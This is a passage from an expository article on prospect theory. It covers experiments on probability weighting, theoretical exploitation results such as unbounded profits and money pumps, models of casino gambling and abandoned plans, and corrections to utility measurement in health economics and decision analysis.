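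Bernheim and Sprenger had already tried to rule out the second objection with a version in which the two gambles had no outcome in common. *Robustness of Rank Independence in Risky Choice* (Bernheim, Royer and Sprenger, 2022) reports seven new online experiments that answer more of the objections. Subjects saw pictures of the gambles and practiced drawing from them. In six of the experiments they made 9 decisions instead of 585 small choices, and in some all the outcomes were 16 times larger. The table compares the average results with predictions from Tversky and Kahneman's median estimates.

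| Third outcome X | Rank of the $24 | Predicted k | Average k |
|---|---|---|---|
| $31 | middle | $1.67 | $4.39 |
| $22 | best | $3.22 | $4.34 |
| $3 | best, with the $18 now in the middle | $9.40 | $4.47 |

*The averages cover all seven experiments, scaled to a $5 raise.*

Wakker objected that most of these experiments had raised the outcomes but not the differences between them, which are what give people a reason to think. He saw a hint of rank dependence in the one experiment that paid some subjects and also raised the difference, to $20. But the change there, about 15%, was in the wrong direction, since the outcome got less weight when it became the best one and the theory requires it to get more. The change was only about two standard errors, but Birnbaum and McIntosh had reported one in the same direction in 1996, and Wakker considered their finding a more serious violation than the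 absence of any effect.

It is still reasonable to suspect that subjects in the new experiments used a rule of thumb. The $24 and the $18 had equal chances in all of them, so "take a little less than $5 off for the $5 added" was an easy answer. A rule of thumb explains the 2020 experiment less well, because the chances varied and the answers varied with them. Bernheim and Sprenger published a further response in 2023, and Wakker (2024) answered it in a note, but the two sides did not agree. Wakker lists 59 published violations of prospect theory, but holds that its successes are more numerous and that no better theory is available.

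### Data from 2026

Newer experiments have looked at a wider range of probabilities than the classic examples. McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences*, recruited 2,102 people online and asked for valuations in connected problems such as this one:

- a sure $27, or a 90% chance of $35;
- a sure $27, or a 90% chance of $27 and a 9% chance of $35;
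- a 10% chance of $27, or a 9% chance of $35.

Expected utility predicts the same attitude to risk in all three problems. Under cumulative prospect theory with the 1992 estimates, the sure $27 is worth the most. The mixed gamble in the second problem is worth 96% as much, and the 90% chance of $35 is worth 89% as much. The mixed gamble is worth less than the sure $27 because even a 1% chance of nothing greatly reduces the weight on a nearly sure gain.

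People behaved much as prospect theory predicts when the probabilities were close to those in the classic examples, but not elsewhere. In much of the range they found the mixture more attractive than either of its components, and their answers to the second and third problems differed in the opposite direction from the one Maurice Allais made famous in 1953. No leading theory fits this combination. It was also the most common pattern among individuals, but it accounted for only 15% of the observations, and about half of the variation in the answers was noise. McGranaghan and colleagues proposed a new model in which people trade off the chance of winning anything against the average worth of what they might win.

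In *What Do We Really Know About Risk Preferences for Binary Lotteries?* (2026), Farres, O'Donoghue and Sprenger collected 24,000 valuations from 800 people. For each question, participants gave the sum that, received with probability r, would be as good as $30 received with probability p × r. If r is 100%, the answer is an ordinary certainty equivalent. The table shows the average answers next to the predictions of the 1992 estimates.

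| | p = 10% | p = 50% | p = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum with the same expected value | $3.00 | $15.00 | $27.00 |
| r = 100%: average answer | $6.33 | $12.74 | $20.77 |
| r = 100%: predicted | $4.44 | $11.21 | $20.38 |
| r = 1%: average answer | $8.69 | $14.98 | $20.46 |
| r = 1%: predicted | $6.53 | $19.15 | $28.04 |

The predictions are fairly good for ordinary certainty equivalents, especially for the likely gain, although the estimates are more than thirty years old. When both chances are tiny, the theory predicts risk seeking at all three values of p, since a 0.9% chance and a 1% chance get almost the same weight. People instead avoided risk when p was 90%, as they did with sure sums. Their answers depended mainly on the ratio of the two probabilities, as if they had divided out the common factor. The evidence is weaker at r = 1% than at 100%, because a 0.9% chance of $30 is worth 27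 cents on average, which gives people little reason to think hard.

### Unlimited profits

A seller can exploit customers who follow cumulative prospect theory for unlimited profit. Azevedo and Gottlieb (2012) proved this in *Risk-neutral firms can extract unbounded profits from consumers with prospect theory preferences*, under conditions that nearly all the formulas in the literature satisfy.

The mechanism uses a lottery ticket with a very small chance p of a very large prize x. When p is tiny, the weight w(p) is close to p^0.61. To keep the ticket's subjective value constant as p shrinks, the seller must keep p^0.61 × x^0.88 constant, so x must grow in proportion to p^(−0.61/0.88). The expected payout p × x is then proportional to p^(1 − 0.61/0.88), or about p^0.31, which goes to zero as p does. The same happens whenever the exponent of the weighting function is smaller than the exponent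 of the value function.

The table shows this for a $100 ticket and a customer whose preferences match Tversky and Kahneman's median estimates, including loss aversion. Each prize is just large enough to make her buy the ticket.

| Chance of winning | Prize | Expected payout | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | $6,400 | $64 | $36 |
| 1 in 10,000 | $150,000 | $15 | $85 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $3.6 million | $3.60 | $96 |

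The profit approaches the full price of the ticket, and nothing in the theory limits the price. Because gains and losses have the same exponent, she will also buy a ticket at ten times the price if the prize is ten times as large, which multiplies the profit by ten. Azevedo and Gottlieb found that, for the same reason, there is always another gamble that both the firm and the customer prefer. A market with such customers therefore has no equilibrium.

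Liu, Miller and Psomas, in *Risk Robust Mechanism Design for a Prospect Theoretic Buyer*, reached a similar result with a linear value function, so the probability weights alone are enough to produce it. They called the conclusions absurd and studied sellers limited to certain simple kinds of offer. For three of the four kinds, a seller who ignores the customer's weights and sells the items either separately or as one bundle at a fixed price earns at least a constant fraction of the best possible revenue.

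A value function that levels off for losses as well as gains, as the two-piece exponential curve does, makes the customer easier to exploit, even though its ceiling on gains means that no prize can make up for a tiny enough chance of winning it. Suppose μ = ν = 1/1,000 and the loss-aversion coefficient is 2.25. With the 1992 weights, she accepts a 90% chance of winning $800 even if the other 10% is a chance of losing a million dollars, or any larger sum, because the value of a loss never falls below −2,250 units.

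These results show more about the formulas than about real customers. People can't lose more than they own, and most of the managers in the 1980 study avoided risk when a loss might ruin their firm. The lottery tickets also depend on probabilities far below 5%, the lowest value at which Tversky and Kahneman trusted their function.

### The St. Petersburg gamble again

By the same comparison of exponents, probability weighting brings back the St. Petersburg paradox, which Bernoulli had resolved with his logarithmic curve. With an exponent of 0.88, the coin game is worth about $8 without weighting, but its value becomes infinite with the 1992 weights.

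The prize for a first head on toss n is 2^(n−1), and its value grows by a factor of 2^0.88 with each toss. Its decision weight, w(1/2^(n−1)) − w(1/2^n), eventually shrinks by a factor of 2^0.61. Each toss therefore eventually adds about 2^0.27 = 1.21 times as much value as the one before, so the sum is infinite. The first prize contributes 0.58, the eleventh 2.2 and the twenty-first 14.6. The sum is finite only if the exponent of the value function is smaller than that of the weighting function, as Pavlo Blavatskyy pointed out in "Back to the St. Petersburg Paradox?" (2005).

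Other popular weighting functions make this worse. *The Probability Weighting Function* (Prelec, 1998) proposes w(p) = e^(−(−ln p)^a), with a between 0 and 1, which falls more slowly than any positive power of p as p goes to zero. The game then has infinite value for every power value function, however concave.

Marc Oliver Rieger and Mei Wang (2006) proposed a weighting function with a finite slope at zero, which limits the factor by which a tiny chance can be overweighted. This makes the value of the St. Petersburg game finite for any power function with an exponent below 1. But as long as a 1% chance keeps a weight near 0.055, the seller can still profit from the first ticket in the table and can multiply its price and prize by any number.

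## Choices in sequence: shifting reference points and abandoned plans

A person who makes several risky choices in a row can contradict herself even if each choice looks sensible. She may plan what to do after a win and after a loss, get one of those results, and then do something else. Under prospect theory, this can happen because the reference point may move after each result and because the weight of an outcome changes as fewer gambles remain before it.

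### Fixed and reset reference points

Suppose a person values a gain of x at √x and a loss of x at −2√x, and does not distort probabilities. She has just lost $100 and can now take a bet with an even chance of winning $100 or losing another $100.

- If she still measures from the sum she had before the loss, stopping is worth −2√100 = −20. Gambling gives an even chance of breaking even or being $200 down, which is worth −½ × 2√200 = −14.1. She gambles.
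- If she has accepted the loss and measures from what she has now, stopping is worth 0 and gambling is worth ½ × 10 − ½ × 20 = −5. She refuses.

If either reference point stays fixed and probabilities are unweighted, v is a utility of final wealth, so plans and later choices agree. Suppose she has to play the first $100 bet and can choose whether to play a second. The table gives the value of each of her four possible plans, measured from the sum she starts with.

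| Second bet | Value of the plan |
|---|---|
| never | ½ × 10 − ½ × 20 = −5 |
| only after a win | ½ × 7.1 − ½ × 20 = −6.5 |
| only after a loss | ½ × 10 − ½ × 14.1 = −2.1 |
| always | ½ × 7.1 − ½ × 14.1 = −3.5 |

The best plan is to play only after a loss. When the time comes, she compares the same numbers again, so she follows the plan, although chasing her losses may be unwise.

If she does not expect her reference point to reset after the first bet, but it does, she plans to play again after a loss and then refuses once she has lost.

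People seem to take more risk after some losses and less after others. *Dynamic Inconsistency in Risky Choice* (Heimer, Iliewa and colleagues, 2023) reviews the earlier experiments. Richard Thaler and Eric Johnson found in 1990 that people took more risk after a loss if the next gamble gave them a chance to win the money back, while other researchers found that people became more cautious after losing. Alex Imas proposed in 2016 that the difference depends on whether the loss is final. His experiments supported this, as people took more risk after a paper loss and less after a realized one.

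### Owning, selling and trading in circles

The reference point can also move when a person trades. *Loss Aversion in Riskless Choice* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1991) extended loss aversion to ordinary goods, where giving something up counts as a loss. The reference point can adjust within minutes. *On the theory of reference-dependent preferences* (Munro and Sugden, 2001) cites an experiment by Jack Knetsch, who gave some people a mug and others a chocolate bar and soon afterwards let them exchange. Both groups strongly tended to keep what they had.

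People show the same reluctance with gambles. *Third-generation prospect theory* (Schmidt, Starmer and Sugden, 2008) lets the reference point be a gamble the person already owns, and compares it with the alternative in each state of the world separately. One example is a ticket that pays $100 if a coin lands heads, valued by a person with an exponent of 0.88, a loss-aversion coefficient of 2.25 and the same probability weights for gains and losses.

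- As a buyer at price z, she gains 100 − z on heads and loses z on tails. She pays at most $28.
- As an owner selling at price z, she gains z on tails and loses 100 − z on heads. She asks for at least $72.

A gap like this keeps her from being persuaded to swap one gamble for another and then swap back. Whatever she gains in a state from the first swap, she loses in that state from the second, and the two changes have the same size and decision weight. If losses count more than gains, the values of the two swaps add up to less than zero, so she cannot want to make both. Maya Bar-Hillel and Efrat Neter found in 1996 that people who owned a numbered lottery ticket typically refused to exchange it for an equivalent one, even when offered a small payment. However, Birnbaum (2017) showed that the theory implies three properties that experimental data violate.

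Longer chains of trades are harder to rule out. Munro and Sugden constructed an example with two goods, here called mugs and pens. A person values gaining one mug at 12 and two at 13, and losing one mug at −13 and two at −14. She values gaining one pen at 9 and two at 17, and losing one pen at −10 and two at −18. She starts with one mug and three pens.

1. She swaps a pen for a mug, which is worth 12 − 10 = 2.
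2. After getting used to having two of each, she makes the same swap again for another 2.
3. After getting used to three mugs and one pen, she swaps two mugs for two pens, which is worth 17 − 14 = 3.

She is now back where she started. If she would pay even a small fee for each swap, a dealer could take her through the same three swaps repeatedly and collect three fees each time. This is called a money pump.

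The cycle depends on diminishing sensitivity for losses. She gained the two mugs one at a time, for 12 each, but gave them up together for only 14. If her curves were straight on each side of zero and losses counted more than gains, no cycle would be possible. Over a full cycle she gets as much of each good as she gives up, so the values of the trades would add up to less than zero, and she would refuse at least one of them.

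The amount of loss aversion needed to prevent a cycle depends on the shape of the utility curve. Suppose a spinner can land on red, blue or green with equal probability, and a person who owns a sure $20 can make these swaps in order.

| What she holds | Red | Blue | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | $20 | $20 | $20 |
| After the first swap | $30 | $30 | $0 |
| After the second swap | $40 | $10 | $10 |
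| After the third swap | $20 | $20 | $20 |

Each swap adds $10 on two colors and subtracts $20 on the third. With a square-root curve and no probability weighting, she accepts if 2√10 is more than λ√20, or λ is below about 1.41. If λ is 1.31, the lower of the two meta-analytic averages, she would pay up to 99 cents for each swap. With an exponent of 0.88 and a λ of 2.25, the same scheme needs a wheel with more than 860 slots, so it poses little practical danger.

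Munro and Sugden thought that a theory of consumer choice should exclude such cycles altogether. They knew of no evidence that diminishing sensitivity caused them in real markets, and none of the observed effects of ownership required diminishing sensitivity for losses. They replaced it with a rule that if a chain of willing trades leads from x to y, the person does not then strictly prefer to go back to x. One formula that satisfies the rule values a bundle x, seen from a reference bundle r, in proportion to

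[Σ γᵢ rᵢ^(ρ−β) xᵢ^β]^(1/β), with β ≤ ρ < 1.

Here γᵢ is the basic importance of good i. If β is smaller than ρ, owning more of a good makes it more important to her, which produces the reluctance to trade. Every trade she accepts also raises, or at least does not lower, a second quantity that does not depend on the reference point:

[Σ γᵢ xᵢ^ρ]^(1/ρ).

She cannot keep climbing and return to where she began, so a money pump cannot work.

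Adding up separate curves for each good also has a strange consequence that doesn't involve a cycle. If value depends only on changes, a person who wants to trade one apple for a pear will want to make the same trade again once she is used to the result, and will continue until she has no apples left.

Foresight partly protects people whose preferences do run in a circle. In the mug example, someone who holds two of each and sees that another swap will lead her back to the start compares keeping two of each with having one mug and three pens. Relative to what she now holds, going back is worth 9 − 13 = −4, so she stops trading and the dealer earns one fee. But *Money-Pump Arguments* maintains that other versions of the pump work against people with foresight, and *Money Pump with Foresight* describes one that relies on a persistent exploiter. People may also lack the foresight. Munro and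 Sugden cite some evidence, from George Loewenstein and Daniel Adler, that people fail to predict how owning something will change their preferences.

### Weights that change along the way

Probability weighting can lead a person to abandon a plan even if her reference point never moves. Suppose a draw has a 75% chance of ending a game, and if the game continues she can choose between a sure $3,000 and an 80% chance of $4,000. If her preferences reverse as in the 1979 problems, she plans before the draw to go for the $4,000 but takes the sure $3,000 if the game continues, although she has learned only that the event her plan depended on has happened.

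Robin Cubitt, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden tested a problem of this kind in 1998. They identified four principles that together imply the same choice in both situations. Only one failed, the principle that it makes no difference whether people choose before or after the first draw.

Barberis (2009), in *A Model of Casino Gambling*, used this effect to build a theory of gambling. In the model, a person can bet $10 on a fair coin up to five times and leave after any toss. She applies cumulative prospect theory to her total winnings or losses when she leaves, and her reference point stays at the sum she brought. Barberis fixed it because too little is known about how reference points move. He also thought that a moving reference point would make gambling harder to explain, because it would often put the person at the kink, where she is most averse to risk.

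If she wins the first four tosses, she can leave with $40 or bet again and end with $50 or $30. With an exponent of 0.88, going from $30 to $40 is worth 5.7 and going from $30 to $50 is worth 11.3. She should therefore bet again if the weight on winning five times is more than 51% of the weight on winning four times.

| When she considers the fifth bet | Weight on four wins | Weight on five wins | Ratio | Choice |
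|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first toss | 0.138 (chance 1/16) | 0.093 (chance 1/32) | 67% | bet |
| After four wins | 1 (certain) | 0.44 (chance 1/2) | 44% | leave |

*The weights use Barberis's exponent of 0.65 for the weighting function.*

At the entrance, winning $50 is a long shot, and she gives it about three times its stated probability, but after four wins it is an even chance, and she gives it less than its stated probability. Without weighting, the ratio would be 50% and she would leave in both cases.

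The same effect can lead her to enter the casino. Suppose the exponent of the value function is 0.95, the loss-aversion coefficient is 1.5 and the exponent of the weighting function is 0.5. A single $10 bet then has a value of −1.6, so she refuses it. But if she can play five times, her best plan is to leave as soon as she is $10 down or back to even, and otherwise to play to the end. She then has a 50% chance of losing $10, a 31% chance of breaking even and a 19% chance of winning between $10 and $50. This plan has a value of 3.0, so she goes in.

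She planned to stop if she was losing and keep gambling if she was winning, but once inside she does roughly the opposite. After some wins, the concave half of her curve makes her cautious, and the big prize is no longer unlikely enough to be greatly overweighted, so she stops. After losses, the convex half makes her want to win the money back, so she keeps gambling.

A gambler who does not foresee that she will abandon her plan enters the casino and abandons it. One who foresees this but cannot bind herself to the plan almost always stays away in Barberis's calculations. A third foresees it and binds herself by bringing a little cash and leaving her bank card at home, so she enters. If the coin lands in the gambler's favor only 49% of the time, the first gambler on average stays almost twice as long as the third and loses almost twice as much. A person with the median 1992 estimates enters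 only if she can play many rounds, which Barberis took as roughly consistent with the fact that most Americans do not visit casinos.

### Gamblers who never stop

Barberis's gambler must stop after the last toss. Ebert and Strack, in *Until the Bitter End*, removed this limit and let the gambler's wealth move continuously, as a share price does in many financial models. They proved that a person who does not foresee that she will change her mind never stops, even if she loses money on average. Their result holds for any reference point, including one that moves.

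The proof uses small, lopsided bets. Suppose her value curve is straight on both sides of zero, with a loss-aversion coefficient of 2.25, and she is offered a 5% chance of winning $19 and a 95% chance of losing $1. The bet's expected value is zero, but with the 1992 weights it is worth 0.132 × 19 − 2.25 × 0.85 × 1 = 0.6, so she accepts it. In a fair game that moves continuously, she can create this bet by planning to quit when she is $1 down or $19 up. When she reaches either limit, she can make a similar plan from there, which again looks better than quitting. In a casino with unfavorable odds, she plays until she is bankrupt.

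The theorem requires some chance p of winning that gets enough weight relative to loss aversion:

w(p) > λp / (1 − p + λp) for gains and w(1 − p) < (1 − p) / (1 − p + λp) for losses.

With the 1992 weights and λ = 2.25, any chance up to 7.2% satisfies both conditions, so the bets do not need to be extreme. The theorem also requires lopsided bets to remain available. In Barberis's casino they run out, because only one fair toss remains at the end. But Ebert and Strack showed that if each round is a roulette bet on one number, a person with the 1992 preferences keeps playing to the end, however long the game lasts.

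They regarded this as a problem for the theory, since real people do stop. The same theorem implies that such an investor never sells a share, whether it has risen or fallen, so prospect theory with probability weighting cannot explain why investors sell winning shares sooner than losing ones, although the theory without weighting can.

Vicky Henderson, David Hobson and Alex Tse replied in *Randomized Strategies and Prospect Theory in a Dynamic Context* (2017) that the gambler may stop if she can randomize her decision. Ebert and Strack had allowed her only to continue or to quit, but under probability weighting a mixture of the two can be better than either. With the 1992 estimates, the least painful way to lose a given amount on average is a 70% chance of a single loss and a 30% chance of losing nothing. A gambler at her reference point who wants a small chance of a large gain might therefore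 like a nearly 30% chance of staying exactly where she is. She can get it by drawing a card and quitting at once on certain cards.

This can lead her to stop only if she obeys the card. If she can reconsider before she reaches the door, she is in the same position as before, with the same reason to draw again. The reply therefore shows that the never-stopping result depends on which strategies the model allows, but it also assumes some of the self-control that the naive gambler otherwise lacks.

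### Plans and behavior at a brokerage

Heimer and colleagues compared people's plans with their later choices in a market and a laboratory. The figures below come from the working paper version of their 2025 article in the *American Economic Review*.

Their market data cover 187,521 customers of an online brokerage between June 2013 and August 2015, in more than 150 countries. The customers mostly bet on changes in exchange rates, with borrowed money, and the median bet lasted 3.6 hours. For every bet, the brokerage required them to set a loss limit and a gain limit at which the bet would close automatically. Customers could change the limits at any time or close the bet themselves, so the records contain both the plan and what happened to it.

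Of the traders, 46% usually set a smaller loss limit than gain limit, 32% usually did the reverse, and 22% usually set equal limits, which was the brokerage's default. But when a bet was losing, they most often moved the loss limit farther away, and when it was winning, they most often closed it before it reached the gain limit. Among bets that did not start with equal limits, the median gain limit at the start was larger than the loss limit by 3.9% of the money staked. By the time the bets closed, the loss limit was larger by 5.5%. The original plans implied a few large gains and many small losses, but the traders actually had fewer losses than gains, and the losses were much larger.

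These records cannot prove that probability weighting was the cause. Traders could have been overconfident, or learned something between opening and closing a bet, although the short holding times left little time for news to arrive. Nearly a third of traders usually planned from the start to take small gains and risk large losses.

### Plans and behavior in the laboratory

Participants in the experiments knew the odds. In the main experiment, 295 online participants could bet 50 cents on a fair coin, either doubling or losing it. One group could bet once, and a second could bet up to 26 times, stopping whenever they liked. The third group had the same 26 rounds but first set a gain limit and a loss limit that they could not change.

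Of the participants who could bet repeatedly, 82% accepted the first bet. The figure was 95% among those with binding limits and at most 62% among those offered a single bet. Every way of playing had an expected value of zero, so neither the extra rounds nor the limits made the bet more profitable. Telling people this in a follow-up experiment did not make them less willing to start betting.

Among those who started with binding limits, 84% had set a lower limit for losses than for gains. The average limits were $4.20 for losses and $7.99 for gains. People without limits did the opposite. Those who lost the first toss were 19 to 27 percentage points more likely to still be betting over the next several rounds than those who won it. A coin decided who won, so personality differences cannot explain this gap. The plans implied a 49% chance of ending with a loss and a 40% chance of ending with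 a gain, but the actual figures were 36% and 48%.

This pattern helps to separate possible causes. A fixed reference point without probability weighting predicts that people will follow their plans. In the example at the start of this section, resetting the reference point after each toss makes a person stop after a loss she had planned to chase, the opposite of the observed pattern. A fixed reference point with probability weighting predicts both the plans and the departures from them. Heimer and colleagues also tested whether people start gambling because they like a small chance of a large gain. They offered 148 other people a choice among a sure sum and two single gambles, one matching the results implied by the plans and the other matching the actual results. About 76% gambled, and 77% of those chose the gamble based on the plans.

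But this explanation does not easily account for one of their experiments. After the first toss, they asked 160 people to set limits on how much they were willing to lose and to gain in total, including the first toss, and used those limits to decide whether the betting continued. These participants had the same options as people who were simply asked whether to bet again, but they did not chase losses. On average, their gain limits were nearly three times their loss limits, whether they had won or lost the first toss. Cumulative prospect theory predicts the same choice when the options and the reference point are the same, so the wording must have affected the reference point or how people thought about the choice.

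The 13-point difference between people with and without binding limits suggests that some participants foresaw the problem and wanted protection from it. But people are poor judges of which protection works. In another experiment with 149 participants, people with limits they could override were about as willing to start betting as people with binding limits. When they reached a limit, 81% of them kept betting.

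## Advising with a gain-loss curve: corrected measurements and the dispute over rationality

A client's answers to a decision analyst's questions about risk often trace a curve over gains and losses. The analyst can treat the curve as a distortion, estimate its size and remove it before recommending anything, or accept that the client cares about gains and losses as such and build that concern into the model. In the 1981 pair of decisions, the first approach leads to the risky gain and the sure loss, while the second may lead to the sure gain and the risky loss, a combination that is $10 worse in total.

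In a 1977 report for a US defense research program, Kahneman and Tversky wrote that an analyst cannot infer any consistent utility of wealth from the choices of people who evaluate outcomes as gains and losses. They took this as a reason to give people more help with their decisions and to improve the questions that analysts ask.

### Two questions that should agree

Analysts commonly measure utility with one of two questions. In a probability-equivalence question, the analyst names a sure outcome and asks what chance of the best outcome, with the worst outcome otherwise, would be just as good. In a certainty-equivalence question, the analyst names the chance and asks what sure outcome would be just as good. If the worst outcome has a utility of 0 and the best a utility of 1, then under expected utility the sure outcome's utility equals the probability in both cases.

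The two questions should therefore agree, but they usually don't. Bleichrodt, Abellan-Perpiñan and colleagues (2005), in *Resolving Inconsistencies in Utility Measurement under Risk*, checked this with 65 economics students in Murcia. In one question, the median student found 13 years with moderate pain, moderate anxiety and some trouble walking and washing as good as a gamble with a 58% chance of 13 years in full health and a 42% chance of death. At least a week later, the researchers offered each student the gamble from their own earlier answer and asked how many years in the same impaired state would be as good. A consistent student would say 13, but the median answer was 17. When the first question used 24 years, the median second answer was 27, and when it used 38 years, the median was 42.

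The likely cause is a shift in the reference point. In the probability question, the sure outcome stays fixed while the probability varies, and people tend to use the sure outcome as their reference point. Full health is then a gain and death a loss, so a loss-averse person demands a high chance of full health. In the certainty question, the person has to adjust the sure outcome and seems to use the worst outcome as the reference point instead. Everything is then a gain, so loss aversion has no effect. *Prospect Theory with Reference Points in the Opportunity Set* (Bleichrodt, 2006) lists several studies in which people used one of the available options as their reference point. In one of them, Robinson, Loomes and Jones-Lee asked people to compare a certain state of impaired health with a risky treatment, and found that people judged the treatment's results as gains and losses from the certain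 state.

Probability weighting distorts both answers. Someone who treats an 80% chance as if it were 61% will find that chance as good as a modest sure outcome. An analyst who assumes expected utility then gives the sure outcome a utility of 0.8.

### The correction

Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker (2001), in *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory to Improve the Prescriptive Use of Expected Utility*, proposed using prospect theory to interpret the client's answers and expected utility to work out the advice. U(x) is the utility of the sure outcome x on a scale from 0 to 1, w⁺ and w⁻ are the weighting functions for gains and losses, and λ is the loss-aversion coefficient.

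In the probability question, the person measures from x. The best outcome is a gain of 1 − U(x), and the worst is a loss of U(x). She is indifferent when the weighted gain equals the weighted loss:

w⁺(p) × [1 − U(x)] = λ × w⁻(1 − p) × U(x).

Solving for the utility gives the first correction:

U(x) = w⁺(p) / [w⁺(p) + λw⁻(1 − p)].

In the certainty question every outcome is a gain, so the corrected formula is U(x) = w⁺(p). If λ is 1 and the weights equal the stated probabilities, both formulas reduce to U(x) = p, the expected utility answer.

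Suppose a client says that living with an illness is as good as a gamble with an 80% chance of full health and a 20% chance of death. With the 1992 estimates, w⁺(0.8) is 0.607 and w⁻(0.2) is 0.257. The corrected utility is 0.607 / (0.607 + 2.25 × 0.257) = 0.51, compared with 0.80 uncorrected. Correcting only for loss aversion would give 0.64, and correcting only for probability weighting would give 0.70.

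If the certainty question offered the same client about a two-in-three chance of full health, she would name this illness as equally good, because w⁺(0.67) is also about 0.51. Under expected utility, her earlier answer gives the illness a utility of 0.80 and this one gives 0.67, but after correction both give 0.51. The table shows how much the correction changes other answers.

| Probability p | Utility under expected utility | Corrected, probability question | Corrected, certainty question |
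|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.42 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.51 | 0.61 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| 99% | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

In an experiment on health outcomes, the correction removed the discrepancy between the two methods. The result is more impressive because the researchers took the parameters from Tversky and Kahneman's 25 students, who had gambled over money, instead of fitting them to their own participants. But agreement between two methods doesn't prove that the corrected number is right, because a different pair of adjustments could make them agree at another value.

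Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker recommended the formulas only as a fallback. They thought that, if time allows, the analyst should show the client her inconsistent answers and let her reconsider them. They attributed the inconsistencies to faults in the questions rather than to irrationality in the client.

The formulas leave out diminishing sensitivity, which is part of prospect theory. They apply to a utility of final outcomes and let the reference point matter only through λ, so that the analyst can use the same U in expected utility. If some of a client's caution comes from measuring gains from a reference point, the corrected curve still includes that caution, and the analyst will treat it as a genuine attitude to the outcomes.

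### Valuing health

Researchers have tested the correction most in health economics. Health agencies compare treatments by the quality-adjusted life years they produce, which are years of life multiplied by a weight from 0 (death) to 1 (full health). One way to find the weight of an illness is the standard gamble, another name for the probability-equivalence question.

The correction could change which treatments look worthwhile. If patients' answers imply a weight of 0.95 for a mild illness, a cure is worth 0.05 quality-adjusted years for each year of life. If the corrected weight is 0.76, the cure is worth 0.24, nearly five times as much. Keeping someone alive with the same illness is then worth less, 0.76 a year instead of 0.95.

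A second common method, the time trade-off, involves no probabilities, so probability weighting cannot affect it. A person might say that 10 years with an illness are as good as 8 years in full health, which gives the illness a weight of 0.8. Loss aversion can affect this answer, because someone who measures from 10 years with the illness sees giving up two years as a loss. If she values each year of life equally and has a λ of 2.25, the corrected weight is 8 / (2.25 × 10 − 1.25 × 8) = 0.64.

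Without correction, standard gambles typically give health states higher weights than time trade-offs do. Lipman, Brouwer and Attema (2019), in *QALYs without bias?*, tried to remove this gap by measuring and correcting for each person's own distortions. They asked 99 students in Rotterdam both kinds of question about three health states, then used a long series of further choices to measure each student's loss aversion, probability weights and utility curve for years of life, without assuming any formula for these curves. The two methods gave significantly different weights for all three states before the correction and for none afterward.

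The 2005 experiment in Murcia was a harder test because it compared five methods. Three set a sure outcome against a gamble, and two set one gamble against another. Pairing the methods for each of two states of health and three lengths of life gave 60 comparisons.

| How the researchers converted answers into utilities | Significant differences out of 60 |
|---|---|
| Expected utility, each year of life counting equally | 44 |
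| Prospect theory with the 1992 estimates | 33 |
| Prospect theory with parameters fitted to these students | 15 |

Prospect theory did best of the theories that Bleichrodt and colleagues tried, but it could not explain everything. The borrowed parameters did much worse than the fitted ones and overcorrected for the milder state, so that the probability question tended to give a lower utility than the certainty question. The fitted λ ranged from 1.53 to 2.13, and the students distorted probabilities less than Tversky and Kahneman's students had. An analyst who applies the 2001 formulas with standard parameters may therefore replace one bias with a smaller one in the opposite direction.

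The same experiment suggests another remedy: avoiding sure outcomes in the questions. One method asked, for example, what chance of 24 healthy years is as good as a 35% chance of 24 years with the illness. The other kept the chance at 35% and asked how many healthy years would be as good. Without any correction, the two methods gave utilities that did not differ significantly. This fits other evidence that people violate expected utility mainly when one option is certain. But the researchers picked 35% because people hardly distort it, so the result may not hold for other probabilities.

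Corrected utilities should also predict people's choices. Abellan-Perpiñan, Bleichrodt and Pinto-Prades (2009), in *The predictive validity of prospect theory versus expected utility*, used simple measurements to predict choices and rankings among more complicated health outcomes. Predictions based on prospect theory were significantly better than those based on expected utility for risky decisions, but not for decisions about when to be in good health. The researchers concluded that health agencies should not use the standard gamble, because its weights may not apply outside risky decisions.

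In *Correcting for discounting and loss aversion in composite time trade‐off*, Lipman, Attema and Versteegh (2022) moved from students to the general public, interviewing 150 Dutch people individually. Correcting the answers generally lowered the weights. The researchers also asked respondents to reflect on their own weights and revise them if they wished, and on the whole these revisions were downward too. This is some of the best evidence that the correction brings people closer to what they would say on reflection, although it supports only the direction of the change.

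The study also showed how much the corrected weight can depend on the assumed reference point. For an illness that respondents considered worse than death, the researchers compared 10 healthy years followed by 10 years of illness with a shorter healthy life. If people take 10 healthy years as their reference point, the correction multiplies the negative weight by λ, so a weight of −0.4 becomes −0.9 when λ is 2.25. If they take the whole 20-year life as their reference point, loss aversion has no effect and the weight stays at −0.4, as long as every year counts equally. Nobody knew which reference point people used, so the researchers calculated the weight both ways.

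### One number for risk

Many analysts assume constant absolute risk aversion instead of tracing a client's curve in such detail. They then measure a single number, the risk tolerance R, which is the reciprocal of the coefficient a. The utility of a change x is −e^(−x/R), up to scale and origin.

Analysts commonly find a client's risk tolerance, R, by asking for the largest sum y at which the client would still accept an even chance of winning y or losing half of y. The break-even point is about y = 0.962R, so most analysts take R to be y. For a risk that is small relative to R, the risk premium is about the variance divided by 2R. A company with a risk tolerance of $1 million should therefore be willing to pay up to about $20,000 to avoid an even chance of gaining or losing $200,000.

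Ronald Howard, the engineer who named the field of decision analysis, offered rules of thumb for companies in *Decision Analysis: Practice and Promise* (1988). In the firms he had advised, R was typically about 6% of annual sales, one and a quarter times net income, or a sixth of shareholders' equity. These ratios are observations about a few clients, and the theory does not require them.

The exponential curve is popular partly because it is convenient. The analyst doesn't need to know the client's wealth or choose a reference point. A company can also give every department the same risk tolerance, R, and let each decide separately on independent projects without risking that their combined choices will be dominated.

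The analyst can also ask how large R must be for the recommendation to change. In the 1981 decisions, a client should take the 25% chance of $1,000 over the sure $240 if her R is above about $9,200. She should take the sure loss of $750 at any positive R. With an exponential curve, no value of R leads to the students' combination of the sure gain and the risky loss, so an analyst who uses one has already decided to override that pattern.

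Rabin's calibration argument applies to this curve too, so analysts have to ask about sums about as large as those in the real decision. They also need to remeasure R if the client's wealth changes a lot, since few people keep the same attitude to a $10,000 risk after becoming ten times richer.

### Paying for pride and avoiding blame

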